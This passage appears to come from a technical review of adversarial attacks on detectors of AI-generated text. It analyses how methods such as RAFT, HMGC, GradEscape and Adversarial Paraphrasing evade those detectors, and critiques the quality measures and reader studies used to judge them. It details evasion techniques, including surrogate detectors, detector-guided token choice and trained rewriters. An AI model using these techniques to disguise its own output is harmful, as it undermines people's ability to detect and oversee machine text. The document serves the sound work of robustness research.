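In the example, this rule removes "rejected" and "tested", but it also removes "endorsed", the only good replacement. With a tagger that uses broad labels, "approve" and "accredited" pass all of DFTFooler's filters, and the attack would choose "approve", the less probable of the two, producing "The doctor approve the new treatment." With finer labels, it would produce "The doctor accredited the new treatment." HMGC's filters would leave "endorsed", "rejected" and "tested", and HMGC would choose whichever lowered the surrogate's score the most.

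A grammar checker is an alternative, but it misses many of the errors that these attacks produce. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which the grammar checker LanguageTool found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

### The cap on edits

A cap on the number of changed words is the only constraint that a program can measure exactly. DFTFooler may change 10 words in a 150-word text, RAFT 15 and HMGC 60. In a 360-word text, the limits are 10, 36 and 144. A cap doesn't limit the damage done by each edit, so all three caps would allow "approved" to become "rejected".

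Wang and colleagues varied RAFT's cap on the share of words edited from 1% to 20%, with log rank and Fast-DetectGPT as the target detectors. By 10%, AUROC had fallen to nearly 0 and perplexity had risen moderately. Above 15%, text quality worsened considerably, while AUROC could barely drop further.

When Pu and colleagues ran DFTFooler with 5, 10, 15 and 20 edits, the evasion rate rose with the number of edits, without such a plateau, and the text's GRUEN quality score fell. They plotted this only for BERT-Defense and FAST.

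The starting points explain much of the difference. At ten edits, DFTFooler had evaded FAST only about a quarter of the time and BERT-Defense 1% of the time, so more edits could still help. RAFT uses the detector's scores and had already succeeded with a 10% cap. The same cap can therefore seriously limit an attack that gets no feedback from the detector without affecting one that does.

### What HMGC gained by dropping its constraints

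Zhou and colleagues removed the parts of HMGC one at a time. HMGC had full access to the HC3 detector and attacked CheckGPT through a surrogate. In the table, success is the relative fall in the detector's recall.

| Version of HMGC | Success with full access | Success through a surrogate | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.29% | 46.35% | 6.17 |
| No sentence-similarity rule | 99.50% | 47.64% | 6.36 |
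| No 40% cap | 97.79% | 46.33% | 6.17 |
| No part-of-speech rule | 99.35% | 43.72% | 5.86 |
| No perplexity in the ranking | 98.51% | 38.34% | 5.66 |

Removing the cap on replacements changed almost nothing, so the search probably rarely reached it. The texts averaged about 140 words, and few would have needed 56 replacements.

Removing the similarity rule raised the attack's success rate by only one or two percentage points, but with full access to the detector, the attack already had little room to improve. The detector still caught 2.7% of the machine texts after the complete attack, compared with 0.5% without the similarity rule and 0.65% without the part-of-speech rule. Removing either rule therefore eliminated roughly three-quarters or more of the attack's few failures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changes of this size may be random, but in a sample of about 3,200 machine texts,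 removing the similarity rule reduced the number still caught from about 87 to 16.

Dropping the part-of-speech rule made HMGC less successful when it attacked through the surrogate. This may be because a wider choice of words let it fool the surrogate with fewer edits, and fewer edits may be less likely to fool the real detector. The smaller increase in perplexity fits this explanation.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that success is "directly proportional" to the perplexity of the edited text. In the surrogate results, success does rise with perplexity, but not in strict proportion. From the lowest value to the highest, success rises by 24% and the perplexity increase by 12%. The full-access results don't follow this pattern, since the version that raised perplexity the least succeeded more often than the complete attack. These comparisons are imperfect because the paper gives one perplexity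 figure for each version and doesn't specify which of the two sets of texts it describes.

RAFT's results also count against a general rule that stronger attacks raise perplexity more, because an attacker who can find the right words doesn't need to raise it as much. On news texts with a 10% cap, the evolutionary search of Shi and colleagues raised perplexity to 28.1 and lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.231. RAFT with OPT-2.7B lowered AUROC to 0.001 while raising perplexity only to 17.6.

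### Optimizing fluency, similarity and evasion together

A filter accepts or rejects each candidate, and the attack then ignores how comfortably it passed. If two words both clear the minimum similarity, TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the detector's score more, however awkward it is, unless one of them already changes the verdict. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) designed *R&R*, short for "rewrite and rollback", to weigh these aims against each other. For a detector with the outputs *h* for "human" and *m* for "machine", its score for an edited text x′ would be:

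C(x′) = 5 × min(1 − P(x′)/P(x), 0) + 20 × min(S(x, x′) − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(h − m, 0)

P is perplexity and S is sentence similarity. Each term is a penalty that is 0 once the text meets that term's target, so the best possible score is 0. The first penalty applies if the edited text is less predictable than the original, the second if similarity is below 0.95, and the third if the detector still classifies the text as machine-generated.

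The weights determine how the attack trades evasion against perplexity and similarity. While the text is still flagged, an edit that lowers the detector's log-odds, m − h, by 1 improves the attack's objective by two points. Raising perplexity by 40% of its original value worsens the objective by two points, as does a similarity 0.1 below the target. Because the third term uses log-odds, an edit can measurably improve the objective even when the detector's ordinary score stays near 1.

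R&R rewrites about three neighboring words at a time. It always accepts a rewrite that improves C, and accepts a worse one with probability e^(C_new − C_old). It therefore accepts a rewrite that lowers C by half a point 61% of the time, and one that lowers it by two points 14% of the time. This lets the search keep a change that is useless alone but helps in combination with a later one. After every ten rewrites, the rollback step takes each text that already fools the classifier and reverses any edit that isn't needed to fool it.

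Xu and colleagues compared R&R with TextFooler and with CLARE, which proposes words from context, on fine-tuned RoBERTa-large classifiers. They counted only edited texts with a similarity to the original of at least 0.95. On news topics, TextFooler succeeded 15.6% of the time, CLARE 23.3% and R&R 41.2%. On a fake-news task, the rates were 26.6%, 46.0% and 59.6%. Further tests on BERT classifiers showed that R&R benefited both from occasionally accepting worse rewrites and from its rollback step.

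R&R works on 50 copies of a text for up to 200 rewrites, which can take 10,000 queries. Xu and colleagues didn't test it on detectors of machine text, where the terms might conflict. Machine text starts with low perplexity, and the first term penalizes any increase, so R&R would have trouble fooling a detector that relies on predictability. It could do better against a RoBERTa detector that has learned other cues.

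### When constraints restrict an attack

Most of these rules do little to weaken the attack because they still permit so many texts. In a typical RAFT news text, the attack may replace 18 words. If it has ten candidates for each word and a filter rejects seven, each position still has four options, including the original word. The attack can then choose among 4^18, or about 69 billion, versions, so the filter only changes which words it uses. If the filter instead rejects every candidate at 15 positions and leaves four options at each of the other three, only 64 versions remain, and perhaps none of them evades the detector.

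Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested limits that tight in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people whether replacements preserved the meaning and used the answers to set new minimums for TextFooler, 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. The 0.98 comes from a different sentence encoder, so it isn't directly comparable with DFTFooler's 0.7 or HMGC's 0.75. They also added a grammar check using LanguageTool. The table gives success rates against BERT classifiers of reviews.

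| Constraints | Film reviews, single sentences | Film reviews, full length | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original settings | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| All the tighter limits | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Without the word-similarity limit | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Without the sentence-similarity limit | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| Without the grammar checker | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |

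The word-similarity limit lowered the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the strict sentence-similarity limit and the grammar checker changed which edits the attack made, but the attack still succeeded more often than the original TextFooler on full-length film reviews.

Success rates were low probably because most texts had no permitted edit that would have worked, not because the search was weak. When Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's greedy search with an evolutionary one that used about 160 times as many queries, success on single sentences rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

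The attacks on RoBERTa detectors used much looser limits, so their evasion rates include many successes from edits that would fail a strict test of whether they preserve meaning. Tight limits might reduce those rates as sharply as they did for reviews, although detectors may be easier to fool with small changes of style that don't alter the meaning.

Even the tight limits shifted some of the attack to errors they did not rule out. Chiang and Lee found that many of the edits that still succeeded replaced a word with a wrong form of the same word, as when "Recall Vote" in a headline became "Recall Voted".

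## Judging whether the edited text still reads well

Automatic constraints let through edits such as replacing "approved" with "rejected", so researchers testing robustness also have to judge the texts that an attack produces. They often use perplexity, assuming that a sharp rise means the edits damaged the language. That assumption is weaker for detectors of machine text, because human writing tends to have higher perplexity than machine writing.

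### A measure of quality that is also a clue to authorship

Creanga and Dinu used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 200 samples from M4. Human text averaged 40.0 (standard deviation 19.3) and machine text averaged 30.2 (standard deviation 12.2).

If an attack raises a machine text's perplexity from 30 to 40, the text may now resemble ordinary human writing, or it may contain a few words that no competent writer would have chosen. Perplexity alone can't distinguish these cases. But a strict limit on perplexity rules out many of the edits most likely to fool a detector that relies on predictability.

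The size of this problem depends on the detector. The perplexities of human and machine texts overlap so much that, if each group followed a bell curve, a random human text would have higher perplexity than a random machine text only about two times in three. Creanga and Dinu's RoBERTa detector ranked human and machine texts perfectly in all five domains of M4, while a perplexity-based method had AUROCs between 0.497 and 0.755. The RoBERTa detector must therefore use other cues as well.

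Some of those cues may conflict with perplexity. In the same paper, machine texts were more predictable than human ones but had a more varied vocabulary. On average, 76% of the verbs in a machine text were distinct, compared with 57% in a human text. The human texts were slightly longer, which explains a little of the gap, since longer texts repeat more words. Replacing repeated words in a machine text with rare synonyms would make its perplexity more like that of human writing, but its vocabulary less so.

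RAFT raised perplexity a great deal in relative terms. Wang and colleagues measured it with GPT-Neo-2.7B, a larger model than GPT-2.

| Texts | Unedited | RAFT, ranked by OPT-2.7B | RAFT, ranked by RoBERTa-large | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8.5 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.8 | 19.6 | 25.1 | 30.1 |
| Research abstracts | 12.9 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 36.7 |

They call the change modest, but they don't give the perplexity of the human texts in the same collections. Without it, readers can't tell from the table whether RAFT's edits raised the texts' perplexity to the human level or past it. Creanga and Dinu's average of 40.0 can't be used instead, because it comes from a different model and different texts.

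The detection results suggest that RAFT's edits pushed the news texts' scores below those of human writing. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell almost to zero, but it would have fallen only to about 0.5 if the edited texts had merely resembled human writing. A detector that also flagged unusually low scores could therefore catch the edited texts.

Text can become less predictable without becoming much worse. Pu and colleagues let GROVER choose from its whole vocabulary instead of excluding the least likely words. This should raise perplexity, and it lowered RoBERTa-Defense's recall from 91.7% to 71.5% without any edits. Yet the articles' average GRUEN quality score fell by only 3.6%.

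### Meaning, typos and perplexity

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) distrust perplexity as a test of whether readers would notice an attack. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, they explain why using three short sentences and their perplexities under GPT-2.

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
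| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

A perplexity limit of 300 would accept the edit that reverses the meaning and reject the typo that preserves it. One word has an enormous effect in sentences this short, but the typo would probably still raise perplexity more than the reversal in a longer text. A measure of correctness should penalize "goodd", since it is a visible mistake. The problem is using one number to judge both correctness and meaning.

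Perplexity can also give the less readable text the better score, as two of RAFT's published examples show. In a text about a ban in Urumqi, the attack changed "in" to "within", "reported" to "announced" and "is" to "represents". The result reads normally, and its perplexity is 36.7. In a text about a car crash, the cars now "crash into a nearby timber" and a driver has "endured serious wound", but the perplexity is only 17.3, so a limit of 20 would accept this text and reject the one about Urumqi.

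Much of this difference existed before the attack, since the unedited texts had perplexities of 17.0 and 6.3. Comparing each text with its own original is therefore fairer than setting one limit for all of them. This comparison ranks the two texts correctly, with increases of 2.2 and 2.7 times, but the gap is too small to reliably distinguish good edits from bad ones.

### What GRUEN adds

Pu and colleagues used GRUEN because it needs no human-written reference text and they had too many datasets for a study with readers. They report that its developers found it closer to human judgments than any other automatic measure of linguistic quality. It combines several parts:

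- **Grammar:** the text's perplexity according to BERT, together with the verdict of a second BERT model, fine-tuned on sentences that people had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical.
- **Repetition:** four comparisons between sentences, including how many words they share and the length of the longest string of characters they have in common.
- **Focus:** how close neighboring sentences are in meaning.

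The full design also includes a check on the order of sentences, but the code that Pu and colleagues obtained leaves it out.

GRUEN does not compare the edited text with the original. If an attack changes "approved" to "rejected" in a news story about a court appeal, the story can score just as well as before, even though it is now false. The repetition score may even improve when an attack replaces a repeated word with several different synonyms.

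The grammar score may also be unreliable. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable, much like the one in GRUEN. It rated the word salad from one attack as very acceptable, so they switched to a score based on the probability a language model assigned to each sentence. That score agreed well with human ratings of fluency for the three attacks they checked. In a detector test, though, probability-based scores, including GRUEN's BERT perplexity, bring back the conflict between quality and evasion.

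GRUEN scores are informative only when they compare the same articles before and after an attack. In Pu and colleagues' tests, the unedited machine articles used against BERT-Defense averaged 0.652, while those used against one of the GLTR detectors averaged 0.719 even after TextFooler had altered them. The two sets came from different text generator setups, so the higher score doesn't mean that TextFooler's edits read better than untouched text. Even when the articles are the same, nobody has established how large a drop in score a reader would notice.

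### Why a similarity of 0.9999 may say little

Wang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.9999 with RoBERTa-large, but they don't report the similarity between unrelated texts. That may also be close to 1, so the high score may not mean that the edits preserved the meaning almost perfectly.

Language models that nobody has trained to compare texts often produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose each text's vector consists of a component shared by all texts, with length *c*, and a component specific to that text, with length *d*. If the specific components of two unrelated texts are at right angles, their similarity is

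cos = c² / (c² + d²)

Two texts with nothing in common have a similarity of 0.99 when *c* is ten times *d*, and 0.9999 when *c* is a hundred times *d*.

Researchers can correct for this by measuring the average similarity *b* of unrelated texts and rescaling each score *s*:

s′ = (s − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. With Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, RAFT's news texts scored about 0.975 before rescaling. If unrelated news texts averaged 0.60 with those models, RAFT's rescaled score would be 0.94, which is still high. If they averaged 0.95, it would be 0.50.

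### What readers notice

The largest reader study here is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). It had 378 adult participants, about half recruited through a paid survey platform and the rest through universities and social media. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Nine word-replacement attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, had altered some of them to fool sentiment classifiers.

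Each participant first read ten texts one at a time, five original and five attacked, and never saw two versions of the same text. For each, they judged whether it was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more attacked texts and tried to pick out the changed words before comparing each text with its original.

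| Judgment | Original texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of alteration by a computer | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Reader's label matched the true label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.60 |

The 21.4% suspicion rate for the original texts is as important as the 60.3% for the attacked ones, because without it we couldn't tell how much of the suspicion came from the attacks and how much from readers looking for something odd. The least suspicious attack still aroused suspicion in 46.5% of cases, and TextFooler in 61.5%. When participants knew how many words had changed, they correctly identified 52% of them.

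Readers were much more likely to suspect an attacked text if they found it unclear. They suspected 87% of the texts they rated least clear and 26% of those they rated clearest.

The results on grammar may be reversed because of a mix-up in the coding. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of attacked texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than of those in which they saw none (73.0%). But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the "yes" and "no" columns in their table record answers to that question, readers were more suspicious of the texts in which they saw errors.

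A second oddity in the data supports this explanation. When participants saw attacked texts alone, an attack called CLARE appeared to have the most grammar errors of the nine attacks and BERT-Attack the fewest. These two switched places when participants saw the attacked texts beside the originals and were asked directly about new errors. Reversing the first set of answers would remove the contradiction.

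The side-by-side results don't depend on that coding. Readers found new grammar errors in 40.6% of the attacked texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

These figures probably overstate how suspicious readers would be of most attacks on detectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion grew with the share of words changed, and the attacks behind these figures could change up to 40% of the words. When readers judged attacked texts shown alone, only about 13% of their judgments were of texts with 10% or fewer of the words changed. By comparison, RAFT changes 10% of the words, and DFTFooler changes about 3% in a long article. However, a longer text has more places where a reader might stumble, and an odd synonym may stand out more in formal writing than in an online review.

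*Elephant in the Room* reached a more favorable conclusion about TextFooler. Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers whether edited Yelp reviews were good paraphrases, how natural they read, and whether their sentiment was positive or negative. They tested three attacks at a weak and a strong setting, with 50 edited texts for each combination, and included 50 unedited texts as a baseline for the last two questions. Workers had to pass a quiz and keep answering hidden control questions correctly.

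At the strong setting, TextFooler's texts read slightly more naturally than the originals. With only 50 texts per group, the difference could be chance, but the edits clearly did no great harm to fluency. Xu and colleagues limited TextFooler to between one and seven replacements per text, and the strong setting lowered the classifier's accuracy only to about 70%. The texts on which the attack succeeded were therefore the easier ones, and may have needed few changes.

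An edited review could be fluent and still have the wrong meaning. For all three attacks, readers' judgments of sentiment matched the original less often than they did for unedited reviews, so some edits changed the classifier's prediction by changing what the review meant. Ratings of naturalness alone would not have shown this.

### RAFT's crowd study

Wang and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that RAFT's texts are indistinguishable from human writing. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare human texts with machine texts that RAFT had edited. Workers could pick the better text, express no preference, or rate both equally bad.

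| Answer | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human text is better | 185 | 46.7% |
| No preference | 182 | 46.0% |
| Both equally bad | 29 | 7.3% |
| RAFT's text is better | None reported | – |
| Total | 396 | 100% |

The first three rows add up to 396, which leaves no responses in favor of RAFT's text. Wang and colleagues may have counted such responses among the 182, since they treated a preference for RAFT's text the same as no preference when deciding whether a pair was indistinguishable. The paper doesn't give a breakdown of the 182.

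Wang and colleagues excluded the 29 "equally bad" responses, ran a binomial test and took the p-value of 0.917 as support for their claim. That p-value comes from testing whether 185 and 182 are consistent with an even split between "the human text is better" and "no preference". But if readers couldn't tell the texts apart, those who did choose would favor each text about equally often, and any number of others might have no preference, so there is no reason to expect that even split. By this test, the result would have counted against their claim if 300 people had expressed no preference and only 67 had preferred the human text.

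The test should compare how many people preferred each text. If the 182 had no preference, the split is 185 to 0 in favor of the human text, and the chance of a split that lopsided between equally good texts is less than one in 10⁵⁵. If some of the 182 preferred RAFT's text, the human text's lead would still be statistically significant at the 5% level unless about 150 or more of them did.

A high p-value, even from a correctly chosen test, doesn't prove that two texts are indistinguishable. Suppose 60% of readers would prefer the human text and a study asks 100 of them to choose. The usual test would miss that preference about half the time. Small or careless studies are more likely to find no difference, so finding none is evidence of quality only if the study was likely to detect a real one.

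Several details suggest that this one may not have been:

- **Reading time.** Workers earned $0.05 per comparison, and Wang and colleagues estimated their wage at $9 an hour, which allows 20 seconds for each. If the human texts were about as long as RAFT's 181-word news texts, a worker would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute, several times the normal speed.
- **Missing responses.** Three workers were supposed to judge each pair. One hundred pairs from each of the three collections would give 900 responses, and 100 pairs in total would give 300. The reported 396 matches neither.
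- **The control.** Workers compared RAFT's texts with human writing and never with the unedited machine texts. A preference for the human text could reflect GPT-3.5-Turbo's style instead of RAFT's edits. Equally, if the machine texts were better than the human ones to begin with, the edits could have done real damage and still left the two level.

Wang and colleagues also report strong agreement among the workers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.774 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They present this as a sign of reliability, but it casts some doubt on their conclusion. It implies that workers tended to agree on *which* pairs had a better human text, which would be unlikely if they were guessing.

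The paper's abstract describes the attack as "grammar error-free", but its own examples make that claim harder to accept. The phrase "endured serious wound" lacks an article. Elsewhere, a crash that "claimed the lives of two young children" now "claimed the deaths of two young minors", people in the crash story are "pronounced dead at the vicinity", and President Reagan is shot after he "delivered a dialogue". A part-of-speech filter accepts all of these because each noun replaces another noun. They are clearly better than the older evolutionary search's version of the first crash story, which changed a driver's "speeds" to "quickens", but many readers would still pause over them.

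Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger studies are necessary. Their results support the more modest conclusion that workers reading quickly often had no strong objection to the edited texts.

### A reader study for attacks on detectors

A tester could start with a random sample of machine texts that evaded the detector after editing, since hand-picked examples can make an attack look better or worse than it is. The main control would be the same texts before the attack, so that any difference comes from the edits. Human texts on similar subjects would show how suspicious readers are of ordinary writing. Machine texts with the same number of words replaced by random synonyms would show whether the attack's substitutions harm the writing more or less than random ones.

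Readers should not know which version they have, and no reader should see two versions of the same text before the final comparison. They would answer the questions separately, in this order:

| Subject | Question | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Does this text contain mistakes? Mark them. | One text |
| Suspicion | Do you think a program has replaced words in this text? | One text |
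| Authorship | Did a person or a language model write this text? | One text |
| Meaning | Do these two texts mean the same? Mark any differences. | The original and an edited version |

Readers judge meaning last because seeing the original reveals the edits. Some of the pairs they compare should contain an original and a careful human revision, to show how often readers object to harmless changes.

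Studies of attacks on detectors should ask readers separately whether a text seems altered and whether a machine wrote it. Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only "written by a human" and "computer-altered", and an unedited machine text is neither. Readers may also recognize a fluent machine text as machine-written without noticing any replaced words, even when the attack has fooled the detector.

Raters' pay should cover the time they need to read both texts. At 240 words a minute, reading two 180-word texts takes a minute and a half, not counting the time to mark differences.

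The tester should also decide in advance how large an increase in suspicion would be acceptable, then check whether the study can rule out a larger one. If readers suspect 20% of the texts both before and after the attack, a study needs about 200 independent judgments of each version for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of ten percentage points, and about 800 for five points. Repeated judgments by one reader, or of one text, aren't independent, so a study that includes them would need more.

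## Rewriting passages instead of changing words

A tester can avoid most awkward replacements by having a language model rewrite the whole passage. The model picks each word to fit the ones before it, so the grammar is usually right without a part-of-speech rule or a grammar checker. This makes rewriting the natural comparison for word-level attacks. If fluency constraints limit those attacks, a method that doesn't need them should evade detectors more easily.

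Rewriting a whole passage gives an attacker less control over the result than changing individual words. A rewriter might turn "The doctor approved the new treatment after a short trial" into "After a brief trial, the doctor approved the new therapy" or "After a brief trial, the doctor recommended the new therapy". Both read well, but the second makes a different claim. A 10% cap on changed words would reject both, so testers usually drop the cap and measure afterward how much of the wording and meaning was preserved.

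### Rewriting that ignores the detector

DIPPER is a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it evaded OpenAI's detector only 4% of the time. Its training data pairs paragraphs from different English translations of the same novels, according to Meng and colleagues. This teaches the model to express the same content in different words. Users can adjust how much it changes the vocabulary and the order, but only in coarse steps.

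Zhou and colleagues tried DIPPER and several other rewriters on the same texts they later attacked with HMGC. For back-translation, they translated each text from English to German and back. They instructed Llama 2 to make the new version as different from the original as possible. The table gives the relative fall in recall, with unguided word replacement for comparison.

| Change to the text | HC3 detector | CheckGPT |
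|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 0.87% | 9.80% |
| DIPPER | 2.02% | 22.05% |
| Rewriting by Llama 2 (13B) | 3.33% | 7.11% |
| Rewriting by Llama 2 (7B) | 7.41% | 7.31% |
| BART replaces random sentences | 7.69% | 11.05% |
| BERT replaces words | 3.70% | 24.24% |

DIPPER rewrote entire texts but did slightly less damage to both detectors than BERT's word replacements. The smaller Llama model was more than twice as effective as the larger one against the HC3 detector. This may be because a weaker model makes odder choices, but Zhou and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

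Rewriting sometimes works. Meng and colleagues trained detectors on four collections of text, and DIPPER evaded them more than 80% of the time on GROVER's news articles but less than 40% of the time on the other three. They suspect that GROVER's articles differ little from real news in content, so a detector has only the wording to go on, which DIPPER replaces.

### Three rounds of Mistral

Creanga and Dinu asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to make machine texts sound more human and less robotic, and repeated this for three rounds. Their RoBERTa detector, trained on M4, still flagged 95% of the results. It missed 2% of texts translated through French and German, and 6% of texts simplified by another model.

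Creanga and Dinu conclude that rewriting made the texts easier to detect because the detector responds to the variety of verbs. Rewriting with Mistral raised the share of distinct verbs from 0.766 to 0.924, further from the human average of 0.572.

The second claim is overstated, because rewriting didn't help the detector. The mean score fell from 0.9999 to 0.949, and 5% of the texts evaded a detector that had previously caught all of them, which is only a small gain for the attacker.

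Verb variety also rose partly because the rewrites were shorter. They averaged only 18 verbs, compared with 50 in the machine texts, and shorter texts have less repetition. Suppose a text has 50 verbs, 38 of them distinct, with 26 occurring once and 12 occurring twice. A random 18 of those 50 would include about 16.5 distinct verbs, a ratio of 0.92, almost exactly the figure for the rewrites. If all the repeats came from one common verb instead, the ratio would be about 0.80. Shortening alone could therefore account for between a fifth of the rise and nearly all of it.

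Creanga and Dinu also had Mistral write 300 new texts on 100 topics, for a five-year-old, for a general reader or in the style of a PhD. Verb diversity was much higher in the PhD texts than in the general ones (0.948 against 0.818), but both groups had a mean score of 1.000, so the test can't show whether variety raises the score. About 1% of the children's texts evaded detection, including a very repetitive one about the food chain, which had a verb diversity of 0.462 and a score of 0.

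They report that evasion in this test required a diversity below 0.50. That can't be true of all the rewrites that got through, because the rewrites' diversity had a standard deviation of only 0.08, too small for 5% of them to have been below 0.50.

Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that they tested only one detector, and only in English. The detector also tends to flag formal human writing, which may help explain why so many rewrites were still flagged.

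### GradEscape: training a rewriter against the detector

Meng and colleagues' GradEscape uses a much smaller rewriter than DIPPER, with 139 million parameters, and trains it on the detector's reactions. The training minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = α × L_wording + β × L_meaning + (1 − α − β) × L_detector

L_detector is large when the detector classifies the rewritten text as machine-generated. L_wording is large when the rewriter gives low probability to the words of the original, and L_meaning is the squared distance between the sentence vectors of the two versions. Raising α or β keeps the text closer to the original but makes it less likely to evade the detector. No term measures fluency directly, but the rewriter starts from a model that already produces good English, and the wording penalty discourages large departures from the original text.

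During training, GradEscape gives the detector a weighted average of word vectors instead of a single chosen word. If the rewriter assigns a probability of 0.7 to "large" and 0.3 to "big", the detector receives 70% of the first word's vector plus 30% of the second's. A small change in the probabilities then causes a small change in the detector's score, so gradients can pass from the detector back to the rewriter. Once trained, the rewriter produces ordinary words and no longer needs the detector.

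The detectors in the main tests were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2 that missed less than 2% of machine texts before the attack. Meng and colleagues compared methods at a ROUGE score of about 0.9, so most of the original wording survived. GradEscape had the highest evasion rate on all four collections. The figures below are for a detector of the CheckGPT design, tested on ChatGPT's answers from HC3. SentPara paraphrases one sentence at a time. Meng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge changes in meaning on a separate sample of 300 pairs for each method.

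| Method | Evasion rate | GRUEN quality | Perplexity | Major change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 3.8% | 0.799 | 11.1 | 11% |
| SentPara | 15.2% | 0.748 | 16.2 | 16% |
| DFTFooler | 54.5% | 0.589 | 46.4 | 47% |
| Random synonyms | 56.2% | 0.614 | 32.8 | 30% |
| GradEscape | 70.4% | 0.687 | 21.2 | 29% |

DIPPER's texts were the most fluent but the least successful at evading detection. GradEscape's texts read better than those with swapped words but clearly worse than DIPPER's. Seven paid raters also placed GradEscape between the word-swapping methods and DIPPER, though they judged swapped words less harshly than GPT-4o did. Although DIPPER has no word-level controls, GPT-4o found major changes in meaning in only 11% of its texts.

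GradEscape's lead isn't uniform. On Wikipedia introductions it evaded CheckGPT 53.4% of the time, and random synonyms managed 52.9%.

GradEscape's published examples include errors in grammar and fact that its penalties did not prevent. In an answer about cracking knuckles, it lowered the detector's score from 0.999 to 0.009 and kept a similarity of 0.967, but the result contains the phrase "Cracking your knuckle cracking on a regular basis". In a biography, it kept a similarity of 0.982 but changed a painter who had exhibited at the Salon d'Automne in 1905 into a member of it.

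An attacker who can only query the detector can train GradEscape on a surrogate. Meng and colleagues report that with 2,000 queries, compared with the 720,000 predictions used for HMGC's surrogate, they reached about 90% of the evasion rate they had with full access. The drop was larger against a detector designed for short texts, where the evasion rate on HC3 fell from 76.6% with full access to 36.6% with a surrogate.

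### Adversarial Paraphrasing: choosing each word by its score

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. It prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct to paraphrase a text, and at each step the model proposes up to 50 likely next tokens. The method appends each candidate to the text written so far, scores the result with a "guidance" detector, and keeps the token with the lowest score.

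Suppose the paraphrase so far is "The results", and the model gives "show" a probability of 0.6, "suggest" 0.25 and "point" 0.04. If the detector's scores for the three continuations are 0.91, 0.88 and 0.61, the method writes "point", the lowest-scoring option, despite its low probability. The method relies on the candidate list for fluency, since the list excludes words that are implausible under the model. To preserve meaning, it relies on the instruction given to the model and never checks how similar the finished text is to the original.

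Rewriting a 200-token text can require up to 10,000 detector scores. But the attacker can run the guidance detector locally, and it can be a different detector from the one under attack.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 machine texts and 2,000 human texts from MAGE. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 detector in both sizes; MAGE's own detector, based on a relative of RoBERTa for longer texts; and RADAR, a RoBERTa-large detector trained against a paraphraser. They measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

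| Rewriting | OpenAI's large detector, AUROC | OpenAI's large detector, recall | MAGE's detector, AUROC | MAGE's detector, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.789 | 16.3% | 0.975 | 76.8% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.794 | 9.6% | 0.970 | 61.6% |
| Guided by OpenAI's large detector | 0.147 | 0.0% | 0.769 | 14.2% |
| Guided by MAGE's detector | 0.543 | 1.1% | 0.518 | 4.5% |
| Guided by RADAR | 0.538 | 1.3% | 0.815 | 20.1% |

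OpenAI's detector caught few of these texts before they were rewritten, so its recall could not fall much, and plain paraphrasing slightly raised its AUROC. The results for MAGE's detector are more informative because it caught three-quarters of the unedited texts but only 14.2% of those rewritten to fool OpenAI's detector.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this transfer occurs because good detectors all learn roughly the same patterns in human writing, so a text that looks human to one will look human to the others. The AUROCs near 0.5 fit that explanation, but the 0.147 doesn't. When guided by OpenAI's detector, the method produced texts that the same detector scored as more human than most real human writing.

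GPT-4o rated the plain paraphrases 4.75 out of 5 for quality and those guided by OpenAI's large detector 4.48. This small gap is probably real, because with standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.77 and 100 texts in each group, it is almost three standard errors. Cheng and colleagues treat it as statistically insignificant because the error bars overlap. No human readers rated the paraphrases, and GPT-4o's ratings can be lenient. It gave full marks to a paraphrase that changed an upgrade "only available for initial support" to one accessible "through limited channels".

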